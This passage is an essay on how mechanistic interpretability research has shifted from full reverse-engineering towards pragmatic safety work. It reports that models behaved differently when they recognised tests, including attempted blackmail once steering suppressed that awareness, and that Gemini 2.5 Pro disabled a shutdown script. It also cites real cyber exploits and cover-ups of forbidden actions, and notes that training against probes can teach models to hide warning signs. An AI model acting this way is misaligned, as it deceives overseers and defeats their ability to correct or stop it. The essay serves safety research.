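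This work returned to the ambition of the 1990s, looking for circuits instead of rules, and it adopted a stricter idea of explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field as the search for explanations that are "Model-level, Ontic, Causal-Mechanistic, and Falsifiable". Roughly, such an explanation must be about the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, describe how one causes the next, and make predictions that could turn out to be false. The clock algorithm for modular addition meets this standard, but a LIME explanation doesn't, because its weighted sum need not correspond to anything in the network.

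Doubts about whether this would work for large models came early. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from December 2023, a sceptical participant complained that the explanations so far accounted for too little of the models' performance. The sceptic considered the first results with sparse autoencoders good news but still held this view.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was much more hopeful in April 2025. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that the field had begun to overturn the conventional view of models as inscrutable black boxes. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal any tendency to lie or seek power and any flaws that let users get round a model's safeguards. He would "bet strongly" on having one within five to ten years. But he thought AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive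 in 2026 or 2027, so Anthropic set itself the nearer goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Detecting most problems is a more modest aim than recovering the source code, as a doctor can find a tumour without knowing how every cell works. Doing so reliably is still demanding, because it requires knowing how often the scan misses something. Anthropic had found some 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean the researchers had found about 3 per cent of them. He also accepted that a complete list of concepts and circuits would not by itself reduce any risk. His most practical evidence was an exercise in which one group planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. Some of the teams that succeeded had used interpretability tools.

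### Google DeepMind's change of course

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of their interview. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced that they had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and would work on problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe.

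They gave two kinds of reason. The first was disappointment with progress, including their own. Dictionaries of features still left errors that showed no sign of disappearing, and models compensate when researchers remove a component, which makes causal tests harder to interpret. Models had also begun to work through long chains of written reasoning and calls to other software, so researchers would now have to explain computation over thousands of tokens instead of one. The second reason was that the models had become more interesting. Earlier ones did little that resembled scheming, but recent ones sometimes recognised tests or cheated on tasks, so researchers could study such behaviour directly.

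Their main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to zero, because the model often recognised the tests. It was in much the same position as Slack and colleagues' classifier, though nobody had built it to deceive anyone. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector. In its usual form, this is the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts,

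v = h(test) − h(real use),

and researchers subtract a multiple of it while the model runs:

h ← h − αv.

When researchers used vectors to partly suppress Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, it misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. Nanda, Smith and colleagues conclude that a very incomplete understanding was enough.

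The intervention was enough to show that zero was wrong, but the 8 per cent figure is less certain. Some of the bad behaviour might be a side effect of changing the model's activations. The result also depends on the choice of vector, because several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours in question.

To avoid fooling themselves, Nanda, Smith and colleagues now attach each project to a "proxy task", a measurable problem on a current model that stands in for the real goal. They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reproduced activations, then decided that nobody knew how useful a given improvement was. They learned more from practical tests such as the one on harmful messages, where linear probes outperformed sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders were more useful for discovering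 things nobody had thought to look for. For example, researchers found features that were active when a model could recall facts about a person or place. Changing these features caused the model to invent facts about subjects it couldn't recall, or to say it had no information about ones it could.

Proxy tasks can also test attempts to understand a model. Researchers the team supervised compared a model trained to reason at length with its base model. The two differed mainly at certain points, such as sentences beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to check its work. The base model could also do this but was bad at judging when. To test the idea, the researchers let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to tell it when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This work explains one difference between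 two large models and tests the explanation with a prediction that could have failed, but it provides very little information about the weights.

The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve examining the model's internals. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a setting where it would be shut down before finishing, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and they investigated no further. Like Ashby's engineer, they had answered the question by changing the input and recording what followed.

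### Anthropic's update a year later

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes a similar shift at Anthropic. The team's long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had turned towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring models for misaligned thinking that they don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It has kept some basic research on how models think and generalise, though at different levels of abstraction.

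Lindsey begins with the demand for interpretability work, whereas Nanda, Smith and colleagues had begun with what their old programme failed to deliver. One source of demand is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens part of DeepMind's advice. The shutdown investigation was easy because Gemini's confusion was visible in its written reasoning, and the same approach would have made little progress with a model that did not write its reasoning out.

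The other source of demand is misbehavior by AI systems. In April 2025, Amodei wrote that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world settings. By December 2026, Lindsey was listing cyber exploits by Claude and other systems against real people and computers, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's researchers now investigate such incidents and have to explain the causes to the public. They often need to find out how the model represented its situation when it acted, and tools such as the Jacobian lens can help with that.

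The natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, is a good example of what this shift favours. Its training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. AI agents with the tool were also better than agents without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

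*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of DeepMind's post, argues that tools that describe activations in words fail both as explanations and as monitors. They don't explain the model, it says, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and they are doubtful monitors because they can describe thoughts the model never had. The critique adds that competition with simple baselines rewards whatever improves a score, so understanding is neglected. The complaint about false descriptions is fair, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did check their case studies with other methods.

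### The defence of full understanding

Within a week of DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, published a reply called *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Speaking only for himself, he gives two main reasons to keep trying to understand networks completely. The first resembles a programmer's reason for using a debugger. Adding print statements to a faulty program yields a few clues at a time, which can be misleading, while a debugger often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. This advantage matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is well-behaved or that it is scheming.

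The other reason is that future AI will differ from today's. If nobody knows why a method works, it is hard to predict when it will stop working. Gao thinks everyone agrees that many pragmatic methods will break at some point, and that their users hope they last long enough. A commenter on his post added that using such methods can make them fail sooner, because developers who train a model against an internal warning sign may teach it to hide the sign instead of removing the problem.

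Gao also disputes that ambitious work lacks ways to measure progress. Researchers could replace a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations, as Tigges and colleagues later did for single neurons, or check whether a proposed circuit still works when everything outside it carries no useful information. He says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone can devise. He takes this as evidence that there is plenty of room to improve, though a sceptic might see it as a reason to stop.

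His evidence of progress comes from networks trained to be readable. In 2022, researchers found the circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The circuit involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and left out the neurons. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small language models on computer code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left, so each neuron had very few connections.

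One of these models has to close quoted text in Python code with the same mark that opened it, single or double. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. A person can follow the whole procedure. Across a set of simple tasks, these models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with a similar loss.

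This is Rudin's advice applied to language models, and it shows that an unreadable chatbot and no chatbot were not quite the only options in 2019. But the sparse networks needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and even in them, neurons outside the chosen circuits were usually much harder to interpret. Nanda, Smith and colleagues see no sign that such methods will become efficient enough for the largest models, and Gao doesn't expect this one to. He hopes instead for a fully readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, which might contain patterns that make GPT-2 easier to read. He also thinks researchers could link a sparse network to a small part of an existing model.

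Another commenter doubted that "full understanding" is attainable, because a language model contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. The commenter argued that even with enough time to study a particular question, a person could be certain of the answer only by showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which would again require understanding all the detail. If Gao would settle for answers that are much more reliable than today's, the commenter saw little reason to call the programme ambitious instead of pragmatic. The commenter still liked most of the research and wanted it to continue.

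The field's history gives Gao some support, since understanding has proved useful in ways nobody planned. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* cites the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in a text. This work later helped engineers design better alternatives to the transformer. Even Lindsey has used proxy tasks mainly as a final check. According to Nanda, Smith and colleagues, the work on Sonnet 4.5 started when someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. While two large laboratories were moving away from complete explanations, Cammarata argued that neurons are mostly readable and described his retrained InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network he felt he mostly understood.

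### Which facts for which decision

Both teams once hoped to explain whole models, but they concede in their strategy statements that they don't now expect to do so soon enough to rely on it. Nanda, Smith and colleagues say they can't rule out that the larger goal would succeed with more time, and call it one bet among several. This is a judgement about where an additional researcher would be most useful, and it leaves open whether whole models can be explained.

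Interpretability researchers have also replaced the question of whether a model is a black box with one that is more useful for many purposes: what does someone need to know about the model? Engineers deciding how to fix Gemini needed to know whether it was defiant or confused, and they found out by changing the prompt. A bank that must give a rejected applicant a reason needs one it can defend. Rudin's rules supply such a reason, but a saliency map might not. Knowing whether the model is a black box in general would not help much in either case.

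Other decisions depend on a fact about the entire model, such as whether it has any hidden aim. The commenter's objection to Gao also applies to the pragmatists in these cases, because answering a narrow question can still require searching the whole model. Misbehaviour in 8 per cent of cases is enough to make a developer hesitate to release Sonnet 4.5, but finding no misbehaviour would have told the developer much less, since a different vector might still have brought it out.
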